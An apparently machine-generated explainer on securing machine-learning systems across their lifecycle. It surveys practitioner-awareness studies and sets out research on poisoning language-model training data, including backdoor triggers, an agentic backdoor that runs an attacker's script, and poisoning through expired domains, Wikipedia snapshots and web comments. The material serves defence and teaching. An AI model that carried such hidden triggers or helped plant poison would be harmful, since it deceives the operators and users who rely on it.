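# Securing the machine-learning lifecycle: what security teams need to know, the tools they use and how they are trained

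## What can an attacker do at each stage of a machine-learning system?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer could build a spam filter by writing rules about suspicious words. A machine-learning engineer instead collects thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or genuine, and an algorithm works out what distinguishes them. The result is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an email or a customer's question, into an output, such as a label or a reply. Predictive models like the spam filter get less attention than large language models, which generate text, but they still accounted for most industrial applications in early 2025, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

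Machine-learning security is the work of protecting machine-learning systems from people who want to mislead them, steal from them or run them at someone else's expense. It covers the whole machine-learning lifecycle, from collecting data to retiring the system, rather than the model alone. Before a model goes into use, staff gather data, install other people's software, rent powerful computers and copy large files between them. Afterwards, somebody has to monitor the running service and eventually switch it off.

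There is no agreed way to divide the machine-learning lifecycle into stages. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from ETSI, has five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has nine, arranged in a loop because data from the running service feeds the next round of training. The loop matters to a defender far more than the number of phases, since something a stranger types into a service today may shape next month's version of the model.

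### A bank's assistant, from download to retirement

A fictional bank wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about cards, loans and lost passwords. Building a language model from scratch would cost far more than the bank wants to spend, so its data scientists download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download, usually on a public site called a model hub. Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers a little at a time so that the model's outputs fit the training examples better.

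The downloaded model produces fluent English but contains nothing about the bank's products. The data scientists export two years of support tickets, strip out the account numbers and train the model on what remains. This second, shorter round of training is called fine-tuning. It runs on rented machines and relies on dozens of open-source packages. The code, packages, data stores and machines together make up the training pipeline.

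The pipeline produces a folder of files called the model artefact. It holds the new weights, some configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a chat template (which lays out a conversation in the form the model expects) and sometimes extra code. The team uploads the folder to a registry, an internal store that keeps every version of every model along with its approval status. Once a version passes its tests, an automated job copies it to the customer-facing servers. Using a finished model to produce an output is called inference, and the network address that receives the questions is the inference endpoint. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which a trained model goes through an approval workflow and then entirely replaces the previous one.

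Conversations from the live service go back to the data scientists, who pick some for the next fine-tuning run. When the bank eventually retires the assistant, it will have to dispose of the old weights and tickets.

### Manipulation and hijacking

Suppose a fraudster opens a few hundred support tickets about lost cards and ends each one with a thank-you note saying that calling a certain phone number, which is the fraudster's own, solved the problem. If the tickets are used to fine-tune the support assistant, it may start giving that number to customers who have lost their cards. This is manipulation, which means making a system behave as an attacker wants while its owner still runs it. The technique used here is data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the model misbehaves.

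Suppose a developer at the bank pastes the key to the inference endpoint into a public code repository. A stranger finds the key and sells access to the model. The model still works as designed, but it now serves people who are not customers, and the bank pays for the computing. This is hijacking, in which an attacker takes over the owner's machines, credentials or model access for their own use. Security firms call the hijacking of language-model access LLMjacking.

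The two attacks have to be investigated differently. A hijacking tends to leave traces that any security team can recognize, such as a login from an unexpected country or a bill that has tripled. The fraudster's tickets leave no such traces, because they came through the ordinary support form from someone entitled to use it.

Vassilev and colleagues make a related distinction between attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning and attacks that look like traditional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms where models run. Their taxonomy covers only the first kind. In practice, the two can overlap. Someone who breaks into the bank's registry with a stolen password and swaps the weights has used an ordinary intrusion to manipulate the model. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes how an intruder on the platform that manages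 a company's models could steal weights, poison a model or reach the business data connected to it.

The table lists attacks on the bank's assistant at each stage of its lifecycle. Most of the scenarios come from OpenSSF, adapted to the bank. A backdoor, in the first row, is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

| Stage | Asset | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Harm to the bank |
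|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | Downloaded weights and accompanying code | Plant a backdoor, or run code on the bank's machines | An account on a public model hub | Hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning, or an intruder on the internal network |
| Collecting data | Support tickets and the settings that select them | Make the model learn false answers | The public support form, or write access to the settings | Wrong or fraudulent advice to customers |
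| Fine-tuning | Training machines, packages, credentials | Copy the tickets, or use the processors | A malicious package that staff install, or a foothold on the training network | Leaked customer data, stolen computing time |
| Testing | Test questions and pass marks | Get a faulty model approved | Write access to the test data | A false sense of safety at release |
| Storing | The approved artefact in the registry | Replace it with an altered copy | A stolen staff credential, or an insider | Every server loads the attacker's version |
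| Serving | The endpoint, its keys, the data it can reach | Mislead the model, extract data, overload the service or use it free of charge | A customer's ability to ask questions; for free use, a leaked key | Bad answers, privacy breaches, outages, large bills |
| Monitoring and retraining | Logs, alerts, saved conversations | Hide an attack, or steer the next version | The ability to send many inputs | Staff who ignore alarms, and a model that drifts |
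| Retiring | Old weights, old tickets | Recover customer data | Access to forgotten storage | A leak from a system nobody watches |

The access column is the most useful for setting priorities because the access required varies so much. An attacker needs a credential to swap a file in the registry, but no special access to file a ticket or ask a question. Some attacks require more than one kind of access. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in the usual data-poisoning backdoor, the attacker must control some of the training data to plant the trigger and some of the later inputs to present it.

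What an attacker can do depends on knowledge as well as access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and look at the answers. The bank's system falls between the two, and choosing an open-weight model moved it closer to white-box, because anyone who learns which base model the bank uses can download the same one and practise attacks on it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes this method, in which attackers develop an attack on a substitute model and then check whether it transfers to the real target.

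The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers' goals by the property they break: availability (the assistant stops responding), integrity (it gives wrong answers) or privacy (it reveals what was in the tickets). In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev lists misuse as a fourth goal for generative systems. Here a user gets around the owner's restrictions, for instance to have the bank's assistant write phishing emails.

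### How these systems differ from ordinary software

A reviewer who suspects a flaw in the bank's payment software can find the line of source code that skips a check, but the assistant's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers, and no single one of them means "give out this phone number". *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), a blog post from the security vendor Robust Intelligence, argues that even careful inspection of weights will not easily reveal a weakness, and that no editing tool can remove one the way an engineer corrects a few lines of code. The bank can still go back to an earlier version, and ETSI recommends that operators keep the ability to restore a known good state. It can also retrain on clean data, provided that somebody has worked out which data were dirty. The post therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that the bugs of machine learning "can't be patched",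 though neither remedy is as quick as fixing one line. The defences also rest on trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues note that the learning algorithms in wide use lack the kind of formal security proof that some cryptographic methods have.

The support tickets also help train the assistant's next version, whereas payment software isn't changed by the customer records it reads. Anyone who can write to the training data therefore has some of a programmer's control over how the assistant behaves, usually without the reviews a programmer's changes get. OpenSSF gives an example that most checks would miss. A pipeline draws equally on two data sources, and an attacker, probably an insider, edits a configuration file so that 70% of the data comes from the less carefully curated source. The model gets worse even though no record has changed and both sources have passed validation.

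The file that stores a model's weights may act as a program. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks, states that models "are programs" and that running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. The maintainers of TensorFlow, Google's framework, take the same position. The documentation of Apache Spark, a data-processing system, compares loading an untrusted model to running a program downloaded from the internet, and the developers of llama.cpp, which runs open-weight language models on ordinary computers, tell users to keep untrusted models in an isolated environment. *My model is malware to you* (2025) presents an attack that uses TensorFlow's built-in functions maliciously inside a shared model.

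Whether a downloaded model can run hostile code depends largely on its file format. PyTorch's maintainers recommend safetensors, a restricted format for weights, as the safest choice. They also state that they do not count the risks of running untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch, and TensorFlow's maintainers have a similar rule. The bank is therefore responsible for deciding which files to trust, and should not expect a software update to fix the problem if a downloaded model runs hostile code on its machines.

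### Familiar controls that still work

*Introducing MLSecOps* (Neelou, 2022), a set of conference slides, recommends secure coding, secure communications and activity monitoring, all of which were familiar to security teams in 2005, although it ends with the claim that traditional cybersecurity solutions "don't help". A good part of the ETSI standard also consists of ordinary measures applied to new assets.

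The first of these is access control. ETSI requires organisations to decide who may access their models, data, interfaces and training pipelines, and to keep development environments separate, with each user having only the permissions their job needs. The bank would therefore keep one short list of people who can write to the registry and another of people who can change the settings that select tickets. These limits would stop the insider with the configuration file, or at least reduce the number of people who could be responsible, but they would not stop the fraudster, who needs only the permissions that customers already have.

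An attacker who gets onto the bank's training network could run code there with the privileges of the person training the model. Training a large model takes many machines that constantly exchange messages, and PyTorch's built-in features for this omit authorisation and encryption for the sake of speed. They accept connections from anywhere and execute what they receive. TensorFlow's default server does the same. The bank therefore has to rely on network isolation, rather than a password, to keep attackers from using these features.

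Patching fixes vulnerabilities in packages, servers and developers' tools, but not flaws in a model's weights. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update to an AI system as a new model and repeat all of its security testing. Retraining may change an assistant in ways the old tests don't cover, whereas a payment system that passes its old tests after an update is probably fine.

Finally, operators must log what users and systems do, as with any system. ETSI also requires developers who train on public data to document where it came from and when they obtained it, because people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Without that record, the bank could learn that a source was bad without knowing whether its own model had used it. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with the controls in place.

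### How MLSecOps got its name

Two groups worked on these problems for years without much contact, and the academic group is the older. Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues and, soon after, Lowd and Meek showed that a few well-chosen changes in wording could get spam past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into those on training and those on the finished model, a division the NIST taxonomy still uses. The field drew wide attention only after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could fool image-recognition networks. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many later papers treated 2014 as the field's beginning and rediscovered what the spam researchers already knew.

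The other group built and ran software. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces DevOps, the practice of having developers and operators work together on fast, automated releases, to Patrick Debois and a 2008 conference. Security checks often came last in those releases, if there was time, until DevSecOps made them part of the daily work of writing and testing code. MLOps, which applies the DevOps approach to models, emerged in 2015, according to *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025). The pressure to deploy quickly again led teams to neglect security.

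MLSecOps, the practice of building security checks into every stage of the machine-learning lifecycle, joins the two traditions. Neelou says he coined the term in 2017. Robust Intelligence's post also credits him, but its author had organised a hacking competition with him and is hardly an independent source. Zhang and colleagues call much the same idea SecMLOps. The practice is newer than the term, and the guides from OpenSSF and the Cloud Security Alliance both date from August 2025. Patel and colleagues, who used the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS to match attacks to lifecycle stages, found that researchers still mostly study one family of attacks at a time, in controlled settings, and rarely follow an attack through the whole lifecycle.

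## How aware are practitioners of attacks on machine learning?

A data scientist who has never heard of data poisoning has little reason to ask who can write to the bank's support tickets. In five studies published between 2020 and 2023, researchers asked people who build or protect machine-learning systems what they knew about attacks on those systems, and found large gaps each time. The studies are dated because both the systems and the attacks have changed, but most claims about practitioners' awareness still rest on them.

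### Five studies from 2020 to 2023

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their systems. In the paper's introduction the figure is 25 of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that did not really answer. One security analyst told the interviewers, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," and added that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic.

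The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it and recording the answers. Only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. Many analysts assumed that frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with those projects' own security policies.

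In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individuals rather than organisations. Their online survey ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and excluding students left 83. Of these, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks listed, even though the survey briefly explained each one.

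Boenisch and colleagues also combined the answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score, with a median of 0.39. On this scale, 0 and 1 represent the least and most aware people in the sample, so the score is useful for comparing respondents but can't show that awareness was low in absolute terms. It rose modestly with years of machine-learning work (a correlation of 0.36) but had no significant link with academic degree or company size. About 65% of respondents called securing their models important or very important, yet they knew no more than the others. Respondents were probably more aware than the profession as a whole, since the survey was unpaid and its introduction mentioned security awareness.

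Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asking them to draw their training pipeline and mark where an attacker might strike. (The researchers date the interviews to 2019 but explain that COVID-19 moved them online, so the year is probably wrong.) Seven of the 15 doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four thought attacks were someone else's problem, such as a client's or another team's. Three companies had unknowingly made poisoning harder by having people check data or outputs, which they did for other reasons.

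The same group then ran a larger survey of 139 practitioners, funded by Austrian public money and a Sardinian foundation (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*). The researchers had contacted many of the respondents directly in online communities. Before naming any attack, they asked about the most pressing security challenges in the respondents' daily work with AI. Respondents mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times.

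The 40 respondents who said they knew something about adversarial machine learning rated the attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did, and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues had included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, to catch people who would worry about anything that sounded alarming. Respondents overall took it less seriously than the real attacks, and the knowledgeable group was not significantly more worried about it than the rest. Knowledge therefore seems to go with better judgement rather than general nervousness, although a survey like this can't show which came first, because people who are already worried may go and read about attacks.

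By 2023 it was still unclear why so few teams had defences. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on the freelancing site Upwork, paying $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Their employers and clients rarely asked for one, and one interviewee considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing, research papers were hard to read, and podcasts described break-ins but not the remedies. The three who had encountered the subject at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

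### Attacks, break-ins and accidents

Practitioners in several of these studies confused attacks on the model with ordinary security problems. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about fooling a trained model with altered inputs, one participant replied that the attacker would have to know which keys the company used. Another thought that someone poisoning the training data would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module.

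The cloud answer is the more dangerous mistake, because the fraudster who files support tickets with the bank doesn't have to break into anything. The Python answer describes a real way to tamper with a model, though not the one the interviewers had in mind. Researchers in this field tend to define it narrowly, and Mink and colleagues explicitly exclude threats that are not unique to machine learning. Practitioners have good reason to think more broadly, because they look after whole pipelines. The confusion does harm when it leads someone to rely on a control that the attack bypasses.

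Some practitioners also confuse attacks with accidents. Some respondents in Grosse and colleagues' study thought that altered inputs mattered but were not a security issue, and one attributed the problem to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Another had seen something like poisoning when, because of a badly configured filter, a single family of malware dominated the training data and made the new model worse than the old one.

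This confusion could ruin an investigation at the bank. An engineer who sees the assistant give out a wrong phone number may blame the model's tendency to make things up, and retrain it without checking who wrote the tickets. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), developers asked about "AI safety" talked about invented answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability, which suggests that they still think first of accidents. But the question was broad, and someone who answers it this way may still recognise an attacker when asked about one.

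### Was it reasonable to worry so little?

Practitioners may have ignored these attacks because they rarely happened. Bieringer and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and Grosse and colleagues provide the best numbers to support it. Of their 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented their AI systems or workflows, but only five, or 3.6% of the whole sample, described attacks on machine learning. Three of these attacks involved misleading inputs and two involved poisoning, and in two of the input cases the respondents doubted that anyone had meant to cause the error. Six other respondents described data breaches, four described ordinary intrusions such as crypto-miners stealing computing power, and nine gave descriptions too vague to classify.

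Many respondents also had sound reasons for dismissing a particular attack. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. One respondent's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. A team with such data and limited time was right to deal with phishing first.

But the small number of reported attacks doesn't prove that attacks were rare. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and hardly any had tested a model against an attacker before release. One start-up employee in the mental-models interviews was not really concerned about poisoning because the company had not observed much of it, even though its users could upload images. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between having seen a circumvention and worrying about any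 of the attacks.

Mink and colleagues list several attacks that had taken place. In one, attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-checking service, so that it flagged harmless files. In another, criminals fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate their victims.

It was therefore reasonable for many teams to give these attacks a low priority, but many did not know about the attacks and so could not make an informed decision to accept the risk. The argument that attacks are rare is also weaker now. The attack lists in the surveys of 2020 to 2022 did not include LLMjacking or prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

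### The evidence since 2025

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and separately studied students. They recruited participants through posters at a Women in Cybersecurity conference in March 2023 and a message board for Carnegie Mellon alumni, and paid $5 for ten minutes. Some of the answers may therefore be much older than the paper.

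Nine of the 12 participants had worked in security and ten in machine learning. Five had come across a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. Eight had experience with neural networks, and five of those picked poisoning as the attack that best described the danger to them. When asked how companies should protect their models, two participants said basic security hygiene would prevent attacks, again blurring machine-learning security with security in general.

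Kakkad and colleagues' main result is an "expertise effect". They report that concern about attacks was associated with having worked in security (0.017) or studied security (0.035) or privacy (0.001), but not with a background in machine learning. They treat these figures as p-values, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the two things were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

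However, the figures are not p-values, because the calculations in the paper's appendix include only the probability of the observed arrangement of the 12 people in each table's cells. Fisher's exact test, which the team used, also adds the probabilities of all other arrangements with the same totals that are no more likely. With so few people spread over so many cells, any single arrangement is improbable. Even the one for machine-learning work, the most likely of all, has a probability of only 0.101. The last column below gives the p-values from completing the test on the appendix's tables.

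| Background | Figure reported | Probability of the observed arrangement | Actual p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, work | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Security, education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning, work | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning, education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Privacy, work | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Privacy, education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the six is significant. The main table and the text agree on privacy, and the questionnaire confirms that question 3 covers work experience and question 6 covers education. The error is in the arithmetic. Done correctly, even the team's own shortcut would reverse the finding, so that privacy work would look significant and privacy education would not.

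The survey's measure of "concern" also has a problem. The main table takes it from question 13, but the printed question 13 asks whether machine learning is essential today. The answers in the appendix match a different question, about how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. In the table behind the machine-learning education figure, which the appendix labels as a different question, three of the four people with that background chose the top answer, compared with one of the eight without it.

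Even correct tests on 12 people would reveal only very large differences, so failing to find one would mean little. Running six tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If no background mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. A sample this small is better for showing that something exists, such as professionals who have met vulnerabilities in real projects. The survey by Grosse and colleagues is far stronger evidence on whether knowledge of machine learning goes with concern about attacks, and it did for two of them.

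No participant mentioned keeping up with threats through capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which learners attack a prepared system to obtain a hidden string. Seven of the 12 said they kept up with threats, mostly through X and LinkedIn, and they had one sentence to explain how. The questionnaire had no question specifically about CTFs. If a third of all professionals used CTFs this way and would say so, there would still be about a 6% chance that no one in a group of seven would mention them.

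Other recent work adds little on how common awareness is. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes practitioners' awareness as generally low, but relies on earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch and colleagues. Among the 15 industry participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some worried about poisoned data and tampering with development pipelines, while one considered internal models among the easiest things to secure. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for intrusions. The questions were about using language models in that work, so the answers do not show whether they would recognise an attack on one.

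## How is training data poisoned, and how can a team defend it?

Training fits a model's weights to the examples, whether or not the answers in them are correct. One wrong answer about an ordinary phishing email makes little difference, because thousands of similar emails with correct answers outweigh it. But if the wrong answer is tied to something rare, such as an odd reference number, there are no correct examples with that number to outweigh it, so a small amount of poisoned data can have a large effect.

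### How a few altered examples change a model

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs, for instance by marking phishing emails as genuine. Random flips do little harm, but an attacker who concentrates them on one sender or topic teaches the model a specific mistake. A reviewer who reads the altered examples can see that the labels are wrong.

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, so a reviewer finds nothing to object to. Suppose a fraudster sends the bank hundreds of harmless emails that all contain the same reference number, and staff correctly mark them as genuine. A spam filter trained on these emails learns to treat the number as a sign of genuine mail. The number is now the trigger of a backdoor, and the fraudster puts it in a phishing email to get it past the filter. An attacker can also plant a backdoor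 by flipping labels, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in that case.

In an example with invented numbers, a simple filter learns to detect phishing by counting words in 5,000 phishing emails and 5,000 genuine ones. The word "urgent" appears in 2,000 of the phishing emails and 100 of the genuine ones, so an email containing it is 20 times as likely to be phishing as genuine. An attacker then adds 50 phishing emails labeled as genuine, each containing both "urgent" and the reference number QX-71. "Urgent" now appears in 150 of the 5,050 emails labeled genuine, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 13, which is still high enough for the filter to send an email containing "urgent" to the junk folder.

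QX-71, however, appears in 50 "genuine" emails and no phishing ones. Filters of this type usually add one to each count so that they don't treat a zero as certainty. The filter therefore treats an email with QX-71 as about 50 times as likely to be genuine. When an email contains both terms, this factor of 50 outweighs the factor of 13 for phishing, and the filter rates the email genuine by nearly four to one.

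Staff then test the filter on 2,000 emails that they kept out of training. None contains QX-71, and the filter gets 1,940 right, or 97%, as it did before the attack. The filter misses every phishing email that contains QX-71, but adding four of them to the test would lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 96.8% (1,940 out of 2,004).

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which implied that large language models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant.

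The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is normal. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

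At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly broken text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200.

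The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to teach. An attacker gains little from it beyond making the model useless for certain inputs. The researchers also put the poisoned data in the training set themselves, and did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

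The bank only fine-tunes its model, so another experiment by Souly and colleagues is closer to its situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Training a model to give a wrong phone number is different from training it to answer harmful requests, but the bank shouldn't assume that 100,000 good tickets would cancel out a few hundred bad ones.

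Two 2026 studies examine whether poison survives later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only pretraining, the long first round on web text, and used clean data in three later rounds. The poison, about half a million documents or 0.1% of the text, taught the model to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

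One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur on that company's machines. For 92.7% of prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. A rare string of characters, planted in text that the agent read, worked for only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so, as with the spam filter, ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning.

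Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with that number, the rare string worked for 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn and how much training on clean data follows.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, however, found that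 larger models were more vulnerable.

The wording of the poison may explain part of this disagreement. Graf and colleagues drew on only 40 question-and-answer pairs for each experiment, while Hu and colleagues had a language model write varied documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the malicious rule as a fact. When Hu and colleagues used imitation conversations instead, success with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. But larger models were more vulnerable with the conversations too, so the wording can't fully explain the disagreement. Neither team trained a model near the size of the leading commercial ones, so it is still unknown which trend holds at that scale.

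### How poison gets into web data

In all these experiments the researchers added the poison themselves. A real attacker has to get it into somebody else's dataset, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this could be cheap. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

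The researchers bought some of these domains to count visitors, without serving any pictures, and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tried the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Putting a new picture under an old caption has the same effect as flipping a label. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

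Wikipedia had a different weakness because its snapshots, which many developers train on, copied articles at predictable times. An attacker could make an edit just before an article was copied, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, though they expected limits on rapid editing to reduce the figure.

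After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to supply a hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the warning still had no hashes.

Graf and colleagues studied an even more accessible route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They then replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Planted comments therefore survived on about 0.13% of all pages (3.4% ×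 72% × 5.5%).

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 random pages, but only about 6,300 pages with comments. The real numbers are probably higher, because the team posted nothing on live sites and many sites block automated comments. Other developers' filters may also catch more.

### Government guidance

The main official reference is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of its ten recommended practices are ordinary data protection, such as access control, encryption and secure deletion. It also covers poisoning through expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, and its cost figures match those of Carlini and colleagues.

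Later guidance adds to this document. ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's national cyber security centre, published advice on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and that advice refers readers to "AI data security" for the basics. The March 2026 revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), added advice on testing models' performance and quarantining outside data. Quarantining means storing and scanning new data on an isolated system before it reaches internal ones, which is sensible because some datasets can run code on the machine that processes them. ASD's ACSC also warns that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name a victim or a method.

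Two of the NSA's recommendations look weak against backdoors. The first is to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples and the model forgets them. The NSA recommends this only when there are few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues created backdoors with only a few, and a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data hardly helped. The second is to look for abrupt changes in performance to distinguish an attack from gradual drift in the data. This may reveal a crude attack, but a good backdoor doesn't change everyday performance.

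### Six defences and what gets past them

**Source allow-lists.** A team can refuse data from any source it has not approved. ASD's ACSC calls the use of trusted sources simple but effective. An allow-list keeps out anonymous uploads but misses poisoned data that arrives through an approved source, such as a Wikipedia edit, a comment on a respectable site or an approved domain that has changed hands. It would also miss the fraudster's tickets, because they come through the bank's own support form, which would be on any allow-list.

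With **content hashes**, the publisher records a hash for each file and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can't use it to add altered files to the dataset. As ASD's ACSC points out, hashes don't detect problems that were already in the files when the publisher computed them. They also can't protect freshly crawled pages, which have no earlier version to match.

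Strict hash checks also discard usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a 3.3-million-image dataset with what was online in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still available, only 1.1 million matched exactly. A strict check would reject all the others, although most had probably just been resized or compressed again. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image that passes the check.

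**Versioned datasets.** NSA recommends a signed database that lets staff add records but not change old ones undetected. If someone crops an image, the new version becomes a separate entry. Before each training run, the pipeline checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails. This catches a person who edits stored tickets without the bank's knowledge. It misses poisoned records added through the normal process, which the database then preserves. It also misses changes by someone with a valid login, such as the platform intruder that IBM described. Patel and colleagues name Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI among the platforms exposed to this.

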